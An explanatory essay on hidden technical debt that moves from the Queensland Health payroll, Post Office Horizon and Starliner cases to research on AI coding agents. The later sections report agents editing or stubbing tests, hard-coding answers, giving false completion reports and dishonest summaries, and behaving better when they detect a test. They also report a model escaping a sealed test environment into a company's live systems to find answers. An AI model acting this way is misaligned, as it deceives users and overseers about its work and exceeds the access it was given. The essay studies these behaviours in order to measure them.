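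Severity grades can also understate the total work when there are many defects, because people judge each one separately. Suppose a fault affects 1% of Queensland Health's 78,000 employees and a clerk needs ten minutes to correct each case. That is 130 hours of work every fortnight, or a little under two full-time clerks, which most managers would call minor. Fifty such faults would take 6,500 hours a fortnight, or about 87 clerks. Some people on the project foresaw this. In February 2010, a status report to the project's board rated defect handling green, with a note that there might not be time to do the work. Chesterman concluded that the management plan had become a "convenient dumping ground".

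The plan also could not include defects that nobody had found. Brett Cowan, who managed the final tests for an outside firm, reported in January 2010 that his testers had tried only 60% of the pay scenarios and that the rest probably contained more faults. He said the state could either delay the launch for a full test or accept the risk. The Project Board, which had members from Queensland Health, CorpTech and IBM, chose to go ahead, mainly because it feared that the old payroll system would collapse. On the morning of the launch, the committee below it advised that "predefined criteria have been met", although this was true of the acceptance tests only because Change 208 had rewritten their criterion.

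Many employees then went unpaid or received the wrong amount. By late May 2010 officials had logged some 2,800 issues, about 1,000 of which were still open. Payroll staff rose from 650 to 1,010 by May 2012, and the state expected the system to cost about A$1.2 billion over the following eight years. Any payroll system would have cost part of that sum, but the 360 extra staff give an idea of the ongoing work the technical debt created.

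IBM argued that no reliable evidence showed that programming errors had caused the pay problems, and that "defect" should mean only a failure to meet a requirement the customer had communicated. Chesterman rejected the argument about causes and found that the software had contributed materially. But he agreed that other things had contributed too, including Queensland Health's decision to move payroll work from individual hospitals to regional hubs. He also blamed both sides for never settling what the system had to do. IBM left the scope vague because that suited its short-term commercial interests, and the state assumed that IBM would have to deliver a working payroll whatever the documents said. Without an agreed list of requirements, it was hard to say whether fixing a wrong payslip meant correcting a defect or doing extra work.

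This case fits the definition of hidden debt less well than Phoenix does, because most of the debt was declared to the Project Board. Its members knew about the regrading, had approved the new criterion and had Cowan's warning in writing. People further from the project knew less. In July 2009 Queensland Health managers prepared a frank memorandum for the health minister, but two of their superiors held it back. The department's Director-General heard about the quality problems in broad terms, and later said he had relied on the board's assurance that the system was ready. In an early memorandum, Queensland Health had said that testing would assure senior managers and unions that pay would be about as accurate as before. Anyone still relying on that assurance in 2010 needed to know that the criterion had changed.

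The case also shows that declaring technical debt does not make it manageable. The board knew it was taking on hundreds of workarounds and an unknown number of further faults, but launched without finding out whether the payroll staff could cope.

### Horizon

Fujitsu supplied Horizon, an accounting and stocktaking system, to Britain's Post Office in the late 1990s. Subpostmasters ran many of the branches as their own businesses and were personally liable for any shortfall in the accounts.

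Recitals in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Bundle of documents relating to second supplement agreement* record that on 20 August 1999 the Post Office's branch business and its contractor agreed that the Horizon system had not achieved acceptance in its operational trial. They also agreed on a programme of work to achieve it by 24 September. For the second acceptance test, the contractor had to resubmit only certain parts of the system, and the Post Office could raise only certain faults as "acceptance incidents".

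Limits like these can be fair, because a customer who may raise new objections at every retest can delay payment indefinitely. But repairing one part of a program can break another, and a partial retest without regression tests elsewhere may miss the damage. A fault on the excluded list could not count against acceptance, however much harm it might do in a branch.

The Post Office and its contractor knew in 1999 that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong. A form from August of that year, in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Incident Forms re Receipts and Payments Mismatch* (1999), records that receipts and payments on a branch's cash account did not match. Staff had first attributed the mismatch to the move from the old records, but it happened again after the week of the move. The form does not establish that this fault survived until the Post Office accepted the system,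 or that it caused any later shortfall.

Subpostmasters in the 1999 live trials of Horizon warned that "a tragedy was not far away", according to documents described in Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems*. But a working group heard that June that there was no question of postponing the project, according to Computer Weekly's report of a later hearing. The Post Office accepted Horizon later that year and rolled it out to its branches in 2000.

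Over the following years Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office pursued subpostmasters for the money. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The chair of the public inquiry, Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. In 2019 a group of 555 subpostmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon had caused unexplained shortfalls.

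The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. It made 19 recommendations (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*, 2025) and concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. In July 2026, the volumes on Horizon's origins were still some months away. Williams (2026) explained in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the people and organisations facing criticism have a right to respond before publication, and that warning letters for the next two volumes had already gone out. At that point the inquiry had published no finding on whether the Post Office should have accepted Horizon in 1999, so the case against that decision rests on contemporary documents and witnesses' evidence. At the end of November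 2026, the police said their own investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to a BBC headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

In the agreement of August 1999, two organisations deferred work in writing, and both knew what they were leaving out. The subpostmasters were not parties to it. Computer Weekly reports evidence to the inquiry that the Post Office knew of problems at the rollout but told subpostmasters who complained that nobody else was having any. If that is right, the subpostmasters paid for a debt that the Post Office had acknowledged in the agreement but hidden from them.

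The harm was also far worse than in the payroll cases, partly because a false shortfall in a branch's accounts looks just like theft. Unless they knew about Horizon's faults, subpostmasters had no good way to answer the accusation, and courts had little reason to doubt the figures. A nurse whose pay is wrong can use her payslip as evidence, and her employer has little reason to suspect her.

### When deferral is reasonable

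Deferring work is often sensible. Software teams routinely release a small working version first so that users get something useful sooner and the team learns which remaining functions people need. If every gate required a complete product, few large systems would ever go into use. Lowering a defect's severity rating can also be legitimate, since testers sometimes rate defects too high. David Manfield, an expert witness at the Queensland inquiry, accepted that a project may downgrade a defect if it documents the reasons and its board considers them, but he said the defect must still be fixed eventually.

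Waiting also has drawbacks. The maker of Queensland's old payroll system had stopped supporting it in mid-2008, and the system could not easily handle new pay agreements. Each month of delay would have cost the state about A$1 million, and exhausted staff with vital knowledge might have left. The official who ran the payroll thought the old system could possibly have lasted another six months, but expected a real delay to take up to two years. Chesterman accepted that the board's members felt trapped, but concluded that a rational assessment would have led them to postpone the launch and find other support for the old system.

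The choice between launching and waiting depended on how likely each system was to fail. As an invented example, suppose a year's delay costs A$12 million, a payroll disaster costs A$200 million whichever system causes it, and launching early carries a 50% chance of one. The expected loss from launching is then A$100 million. If p is the chance that the old system fails during the year, and the extra year makes the new one safe, the expected loss from waiting is 12 + 200p million dollars. Launching is better only if p is above 44%. The board needed some estimate of both risks, but it had examined the old system's risk much more closely. Manfield found that the board's risk assessments concentrated on known defects and neglected both the defects that testing had not found and the burden of so many workarounds.

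The Canadian officials similarly told the deputy ministers that they lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system going, though the government had helped create the shortage of advisers by cutting their jobs in advance. In all but one scenario, even the officials' contingency plan called for keeping Phoenix running while staff dealt with the problem.

Gartner's advice would have kept many of the benefits of an early release. Departments with simple pay would have gone first, with the old system still running as a check. Employees who were often owed retroactive pay could have stayed on the old system until Phoenix could calculate it. Phoenix did go live in stages, but the executives had cut the gap between the two waves from seven months to two and had put off the missing functions until everyone had moved.

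## Stubs and hard-coded answers

Phoenix went live without several functions its users needed, and a pay adviser who looked for one would have found it missing. Developers can also fill such a gap with a stub or hard-coded answer that looks like a working function from the outside. This is harder to notice than a gap, because anyone who tries it gets a response.

### Four kinds of stand-in

For example, a developer might write a function that calculates a shop's delivery charge from a parcel's weight. The shop charges $4 for the first kilogram and $2 for each further kilogram. The developer can see two tests, in which a 1 kg parcel should cost $4 and a 3 kg parcel should cost $8. The shop also has a held-out test, in which a 6 kg parcel should cost $14.

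The simplest stand-in is a stub, which has the right interface but does not do the real work. Here the stub accepts any weight and always returns $4. It passes the 1 kg test and fails the 3 kg test, but it would pass a gate that checks only whether the order page displays a charge.

The developer could instead store a table of the known answers, $4 for 1 kg and $8 for 3 kg. This is hard-coding, where a program produces the right answer for particular cases without implementing the general function. Both visible tests pass, but the program has no answer for 6 kg.

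A special branch also hard-codes an answer, but inside a real calculation. Suppose the developer's formula wrongly charges $4 per kilogram, so a 3 kg parcel costs $12. Instead of correcting the formula, the developer adds an exception that returns $8 when the weight is exactly 3 kg. A 6 kg parcel still costs $24. With the table, the first customer to order 6 kg would have got an error message and probably complained, but a customer charged $24 may just pay it because it looks like a normal price.

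Finally, the developer can leave the wrong formula in place and weaken the test. If the 3 kg test accepts any charge above zero, the formula's incorrect result of $12 passes.

| Version | 1 kg, visible (should be $4) | 3 kg, visible (should be $8) | 6 kg, held-out (should be $14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real function | $4, pass | $8, pass | $14, pass |
| Stub | $4, pass | $4, fail | $4, fail |
| Table of answers | $4, pass | $8, pass | no answer, fail |
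| Special branch | $4, pass | $8, pass | $24, fail |
| Weakened check | $4, pass | $12, pass | $24, fail |

Storing answers in tables or exceptions is a shortcut only when the program will meet cases they don't cover. If the shop sold only 1 kg and 3 kg parcels, the table with two entries would be the whole function, and many real price lists are tables.

### When a stub becomes hidden debt

Developers use stubs openly and for good reasons. The people building the order page can use a stub for the delivery charge while a colleague writes the calculation. Testers often replace the bank's payment service with a stub so they can place a thousand orders without charging anyone's card.

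A stub in the product becomes hidden debt if it passes a gate unannounced, and the way the developer wrote it affects how likely that is. A stub that stops the program with the message "delivery charge not written yet" is declared debt, because anyone who runs into it sees that the work is unfinished. A stub that always returns $4 gives no warning. That charge is right for every 1 kg parcel and too low for all the others, so customers have little reason to complain, and the shop may not notice until it compares its income with the courier's bills.

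A stub in the tests carries a different risk because it relies on an assumption about how the real service behaves. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test stub that ignores an outside service's rate limits, which cap the number of requests the service accepts in a given time. Even if the developers wrote all their code properly, the product may stop working on a busy day.

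### What Boeing's Starliner tests left out

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, flew for the first time on 20 December 2019, without a crew. Before launch, the capsule set its mission clock from the Atlas V rocket but read the wrong value, so the clock was about 11 hours off. After separating from the rocket, the capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it into its planned orbit, and it used so much propellant holding its position that it could no longer reach the station. It landed two days later.

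While the capsule was still in orbit, engineers searched for other mistakes and found one in the software for discarding the service module, the section that carries the main engines. The program would have fired the wrong thrusters after separation and might have pushed the module back into the capsule. The engineers sent up a correction a few hours before landing. NASA and Boeing's joint investigators concluded in February 2020 that ground intervention had prevented the loss of the spacecraft in both cases, and that testing could have revealed both errors.

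Boeing had tested the mission in segments, because a run from launch to docking takes more than a day. The joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, shortly before the burn it later missed in flight. John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, said that continuing the test through the burn would have exposed the clock error. Tests of later segments could not expose it if they began with a correct clock. More generally, if testers set the starting conditions of each segment by hand, they don't test the handovers between segments.

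The thruster error went undetected for another reason. The real thruster controller was in use for engine tests, so Boeing ran the disposal sequence with an emulator, a program that imitates a piece of hardware. The emulator assigned the thrusters differently from the real controller, so the software passed the test despite the error. The joint review ended in July 2020 with 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. They included a full run before every flight with as much real hardware as possible, and a search for other differences between emulators and the equipment they imitate.

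Testing in segments and using an emulator were each reasonable, since engineers cannot fly a spacecraft to test every change and a day-long run is expensive to repeat. But each saved effort by leaving something untested, and Boeing later had to set aside $410 million, mainly for a second flight without a crew, which took place in May 2022.

### The database that stored nothing

Boeing's engineers were not trying to exploit weaknesses in their tests. An automated search for a higher score can find such weaknesses without anyone looking for them. Krentsel and colleagues describe such a case, in which an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many requests and passed every correctness test.

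The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable rule from a single starting number. The agent's version kept that number and recalculated each value whenever the benchmark read it, instead of storing the values that users supplied. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) recounts a talk about the case by Ion Stoica, one of the paper's co-authors, and calls the result a failure by any reasonable measure of what a database should do.

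Krentsel and colleagues use the case to separate two ways in which a gate can be wrong. They write a successful gate as

E(P, R, M) = pass

where P is the program, R the recorded requirements, M the assumed working conditions and E the procedure that checks P against R under M. The requirement gap is the difference between R and what the people concerned really want. Nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues admit that it had not occurred to them either. The model gap is the difference between M and the real world ("model" here means a description of the working conditions, not an AI model). The benchmark's values were predictable, and real users' values are not.

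They argue that closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. That is true in general, but unpredictable test values alone would probably have caught this shortcut, because the program could not have recalculated them. The written requirement matters more for behavior the tests do not cover. For instance, "Put and get values" does not specify whether a value must survive a crash.

An evaluation gap arises when the program breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the check misses it, usually because the tests cover too few cases. The delivery table is an example, because the shop stated its formula but two tests were too few to enforce it. Krentsel and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for shortcuts that exploit the requirement gap or the model gap, so the table would not count under their definition. Most other researchers use the term for any trick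 that earns a score without doing the task. This difference is one reason published rates are hard to compare.

A mathematical proof can in principle close an evaluation gap, as can testing every input if the function is very small. A circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so testers can check them all. If the only requirement is the right sum, a table of 65,536 correct answers would be a perfectly good adder. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed for a program that has to work in a changing world. Adding reviewers does not solve this if they work from the same documents. A second agent that checked the database against the same incomplete requirements and benchmark could easily have approved it.

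### Comparing visible and held-out results

Held-out tests give a rough measure of how far someone has fitted a program to the tests they could see. Let g be the share of all cases that the program handles by general means. Let h be the share of the remaining visible cases that it gets right through shortcuts aimed at those cases. If the visible and held-out tests are random samples of the same cases, then on average

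visible pass rate = g + h(1 − g)

held-out pass rate = g

and the difference between them is h(1 − g).

Suppose two ordering programs each handle 60% of orders correctly. One developer leaves the failures alone, and the program passes 60% of both the visible and the held-out tests. The other adds a special branch for every visible test that fails, and that program passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones. The programs are equally useful to the shop, but only the second gets through a gate that requires every visible test to pass. The held-out rate measures how much of the work is done, and the gap between the two rates measures how much the visible rate overstates it. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so the gap is not much use on its own.

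*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to coding agents that build or improve other agents, meaning programs that use a language model to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. Of the 25 tasks, ten called for a complete new agent, ten for new features in an existing one, and five for a higher score on an established benchmark. In the first two groups, the coding agent received a written requirement and two visible cases. It could submit versions and get feedback on those cases until it finished or ran out of time or submissions. Wang and colleagues then froze the result and ran it on six held-out cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the visible cases left out.

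The coding agents ran on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even the best of them averaged only 19.1 points out of 100 on new agents and 31.6 on new features. Their visible results often suggested something much better:

| Work | Visible cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven new agents with high visible scores | 90 or more each | 9.9 on average |
| One set of new features by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
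| Ten new agents rebuilt with more running time | 70.3 on average | 31.5 on average |
| Average change on the five benchmarks | +13.1 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on PinchBench, one of the five | +59.4 | −15.1 |

One of the eleven new agents contained hard-coded answers for its two visible cases. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and sent each to instructions written for the categories it had seen, which is special-casing on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues found work fitted to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs across the five benchmarks and in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered new features.

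Shortcuts explain only part of the difference in these scores. For new agents and new features, the held-out cases were designed to test things the visible cases did not, so an honest but incomplete agent would also score lower on them. The benchmark tasks give a fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues drew both sets of cases from one pool. Even there, some of the drop comes from selection, because they kept the version that scored highest on the visible cases. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, the best visible score will on average be almost eight points too high, even if no version was tailored to the visible cases.

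More visible cases did not reliably help. In a smaller experiment on two of the tasks, going from no visible cases to two raised the average held-out score by about 30 points. Going from two to four left the score on one task unchanged and lowered the other from 33.5 to 15.2, though with three runs per condition and large differences between runs, the drop may be chance. Scores could vary widely even when the same agent built the same feature again. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at one feature, so a single good result is weak evidence of how well an agent will do next time.

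Many of the delivered agents were what Wang and colleagues call hollow runtimes, code that reads as complete but does no work when run. They traced 270 held-out runs of new agents, and 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly all because the program crashed or timed out. Those failures are at least obvious. An agent for writing software documentation was a stub in the original sense, with the right interface but no implementation. It passed every validity check, yet left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every held-out case.

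Reading the code was a poor way to find the hollow agents. Wang and colleagues had an AI model grade the source code of every new agent on eight criteria. Excluding the weakest coding agent, code that later scored zero had an average grade of 44.2, and code that scored above zero averaged 45.8. A human expert might have done better, but the result is evidence against a gate that consists only of reading the code.

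AI models also graded the held-out results for new agents and new features. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the task materials and judged the new agents, though it was also a competitor. The scores show no obvious favouritism, since its own new agents averaged 13.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averaged 19.1. The benchmark tasks avoid this conflict of interest by using the benchmarks' own scoring.

Held-out tests can also miss problems, and the database is the clearest example. A held-out test that took its values from the same predictable generator would have passed, leaving no difference between visible and held-out results. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, held-out tests narrow the evaluation gap but share the requirements and assumed conditions of the visible tests. The difference also disappears if someone weakens a check that both sets use. Comparing pass rates also can't reveal untidy code that works.

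Faulty programs can also pass small sets of held-out tests by luck. A program that works in 90% of cases has a 53% chance of passing six randomly chosen ones, and still a 4% chance of passing thirty. Even large, carefully checked benchmarks have this weakness. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to real software, in which 7.8% of the patches the benchmark had accepted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

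### How often agents take shortcuts

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) gives some of the first systematic figures on reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's then-new o3 and found that it tried to exploit the scoring code or the task setup in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, such attempts were more than 43 times as common, at about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually made an attempt in every run.

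METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, or because those tasks are harder. In one run, o3's program skipped the required calculation and returned an answer the scoring system had already worked out. In another, o3 replaced the scoring function with a stub that always awarded full marks. These resemble the table of somebody else's answers and the weakened check in the delivery example.

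These counts are probably too low. METR searched for shortcuts in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by asking another AI model to flag suspicious runs. On runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the inspection found three genuine cases and the AI model found four, but only two were found by both. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR knew about. This estimate rests on very few cases, and it assumes that cases missed by one search are no harder for the other to find, whereas a very subtle shortcut would probably escape both.

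o3's answers suggest that misunderstanding the user does not fully explain these shortcuts. After it had planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that the user would have approved. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It still planned a shortcut in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had used this sort of trick. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

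*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible, so nobody has to judge whether a high score comes from a clever solution or a trick. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and used an AI model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passed must have taken a shortcut. For the tasks from real software projects, they discarded any altered test that either the known correct solution or the unchanged program could pass.

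The rates depended heavily on the kind of task. In the one-off version, OpenAI's GPT-5 took shortcuts on 76% of tasks from real projects, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. With conflicting tests, its rate on real projects was 54%. In general, more capable models took more shortcuts, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the shortcuts into four groups: editing the tests, changing how the program compares values so that wrong answers counted as equal, recording earlier calls so that a repeated call could return a different answer, and writing special cases for the tested inputs. Editing the tests made up more than 79% of the shortcuts by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on conflicting tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly. Making the test files read-only therefore helped more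 with some models than with others.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the wording of instructions can matter a great deal, which seems to conflict with METR's result. On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% with instructions to implement the specification and pass all the tests, but 1% with instructions to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On real projects, a stricter prompt helped much less, lowering the rate from 66% to 54%. But when agents could also end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

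METR's instructions may have worked less well because they only ruled something out, while the more successful ones gave the model something else to do. This is a guess, since the two studies used different tasks, but it fits what Ford and Sterman found among engineers who had no acceptable way to report a problem.

A cheating rate measured on impossible tasks can't be applied directly to ordinary work, because a model has less need to cheat on tasks it can solve. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 54% of the tasks it cannot solve. If it can solve 90 out of 100 tasks, it will pass about 95, and it will have cheated on around 6% of the accepted work. If it can solve only 40, it will pass about 72, and it will have cheated on 45% of the accepted work. The same model can therefore be fairly trustworthy on easy work and very unreliable on hard work, and a supervisor cannot tell which is the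 case from the pass rate alone.

Models have improved since then, at least on tests like these. Anthropic ran its own set of impossible coding problems for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a report published in April on how it tested the new model. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the card, Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20.0% when the instructions warned against it. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 took shortcuts on 45.0% and 37.5%. *Reward Hacking*, another part of the same summary, lists other problems, including agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the fault and agents that entered placeholder data into what appeared to be live systems. Placeholder data is worse in a live system than in a draft because other people may already be acting on it.

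Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported that the company had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks and more impossible ones, and that Opus 5.5 had the best overall results of any model so far. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports early results from an independent benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Opus 5.5 still cheated about 30% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, cheated about 10% of the time, almost always on two of the tasks.

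Fable 5.2 did less well on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring program. It moved work outside the part of its code that the scorer measured, and tuned its solution to the test data. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to recognisable honeypots. If so, the fall from 30% to 10% overstates how much less hidden debt the newer model would leave in a customer's code.

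Krentsel and colleagues describe an extreme shortcut that went beyond the code. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI model broke out of its closed test environment and reached the internet. It then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The test's designers had assumed the environment was sealed, so this was also a model gap.

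### False reports of completion

If an agent edits a test and admits it in its final report, the technical debt it leaves is not hidden. ImpossibleBench still counts this as cheating, so its cheating rates measure how often agents take shortcuts, whether or not they disclose them.

Wang and colleagues checked the coding agents' final reports against the agents' own records. In 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on the benchmark tasks, the agent claimed to have completed something, but its records contradicted the claim. In all nine, the agent declared the work complete. No report that admitted a partial failure contained such a false claim, so a customer could trust an admission more than a claim of success. The products also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered new features, the resulting agent reported results that its own logs or data contradicted. The documentation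 agent that left four kinds of output empty announced that its run was complete.

Anthropic has tested reporting separately, by asking models to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, so the difference between them may not mean much. Mythos 5 was more likely to describe a real fault as a "design decision" than to flag it. Such a description is hard to catch at a gate because it mentions the fault while implying that it is not a concern.

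The drop from 65% to about 5% is large, but the test gives the model a session full of obvious failures, and misreporting can be subtler. When peralice checked the runs that the graders had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the graders at first seemed to be wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did.

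Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes all these rates harder to interpret. When peralice added a line to one honeypot telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of such recognition affecting a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of how the models' behaviour changed as a result. If the newest models typically behave better when they know they are being tested, as Fable 5.2 did, they take more shortcuts in ordinary work than their published rates suggest.

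## Code that passes its tests and becomes harder to extend

Code can carry technical debt even when every function does its job, there are no stubs or hard-coded answers, and the developer's report is accurate. The design may still make the next change harder than it needs to be. The delivery rule that the shop's developers copied into six places was debt of this kind. Tests cannot detect it, because six correct copies of a rule give the same output as one.

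Most benchmarks for coding agents also miss this debt, because they give an agent one task, grade the result and discard the code. They would have to include later work on the same code to show whether its design makes that work harder.

### Agents that extend their own programs

Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison leads SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that makes agents do this later work. Snorkel AI supports the project, and its *SlopCode Bench* describes 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint the specification grows, and the agent has to extend its own program without knowing what will come next. The agent never sees the tests. They check only the program's output, so the agent can organise the code however it likes.

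One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must find exact phrases and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++ files. The third adds patterns that depend on the structure of the code, such as "$X == $X", which should find any code that compares something with itself. Later checkpoints add automatic corrections, rules for resolving conflicts between them, and more languages.

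An agent can pass the first checkpoint with a loop that reads each file, with one branch for exact phrases and another for text patterns. This design is sensible for two kinds of rule, but structural patterns require the tool to parse the code instead of scanning its text. A developer might reorganise at this point, giving each kind of rule its own function so that another kind could be added without changing the existing ones. In one solution, the agent instead kept adding branches to the same function, which by the fifth checkpoint was 117 lines long and contained nearly all of the program's branching logic. The agent had taken on the debt Cunningham described without promptly rewriting the code to repay it.

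By May 2026 Orlanski's team had tested 15 models, and none had solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. Under the benchmark's strict measure, a program solves a checkpoint only if it also passes the tests from all earlier checkpoints. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. It solved 55 if only the tests for each checkpoint's own features count, and 131 if only the core tests count.

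In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on the same problems and describe the models' pass rate on individual tests as close to its ceiling. Agents seem to get most of each program right but miss an edge case somewhere. Under the strict measure, one early miss also causes every later checkpoint to fail until the agent fixes it. Much of this code would therefore fail a strict gate but pass one that checked only the main features.

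### Measuring erosion and verbosity

SlopCodeBench also measures the structure of the code, which the tests ignore. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function that makes no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. Each function f then gets a mass:

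mass(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f)

Erosion is the share of total function mass found in functions with complexity above 10. Mass grows with the square root of a function's length, so a function four times as long has only twice the mass.

Suppose a program has three functions, and a developer meets a new requirement by adding eight decisions and 39 lines to function B.

| Function | Complexity and lines before | Mass before | Complexity and lines after | Mass after |
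|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 16 | 16 | 4 and 16 | 16 |
| B | 12 and 25 | 60 | 20 and 64 | 160 |
| C | 6 and 9 | 18 | 6 and 9 | 18 |
| Whole program | | 94 | | 194 |

Only B has complexity above 10, so erosion rises from 60/94 = 0.64 to 160/194 = 0.82. If the developer had put the same eight decisions and 39 lines into a new function, that function would have had a complexity of 9 and a mass of about 56, and erosion would have fallen to 60/150 = 0.40. Both versions could pass the same tests.

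Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns. One such pattern is copying data by converting it to text and back.

Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (a trajectory is one agent's whole attempt at one problem), and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed, so the programs became more verbose mainly because the agents duplicated code.

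Claude Opus 4.7 produced an extreme example in a program for managing computing resources. The program's main function started with 38 lines and used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had dropped the library and written two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for each way a user might type it. The function had grown to 240 lines, its complexity had risen from 13 to 92, and its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425.

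### Comparison with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski's team measured 473 open-source Python projects written by humans in the same way, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, typically by about 0.005 per sampled commit, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint for the agents' programs.

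The difference in growth rates is partly due to program size. The patch to function B raised erosion from 0.64 to 0.82 in a program with three functions. In a program a hundred times as large, the same patch would raise it only from 0.638 to 0.642, and established projects tend to be much larger than the benchmark's programs. On the other hand, two sampled commits can have months of work between them.

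The difference in average levels is harder to explain away. Little-known hobby projects had about the same erosion scores as famous ones (0.33 and 0.37), so the agents' programs don't look worse just because the human sample consists of polished work. The sample does leave out abandoned projects, though, and people may have given up on some of those because their code was messy.

Newer models write less repetitive code, but they have made little progress on the strict measure. Snorkel AI listed these results in late November 2026, alongside GPT-5.5's:

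| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
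| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

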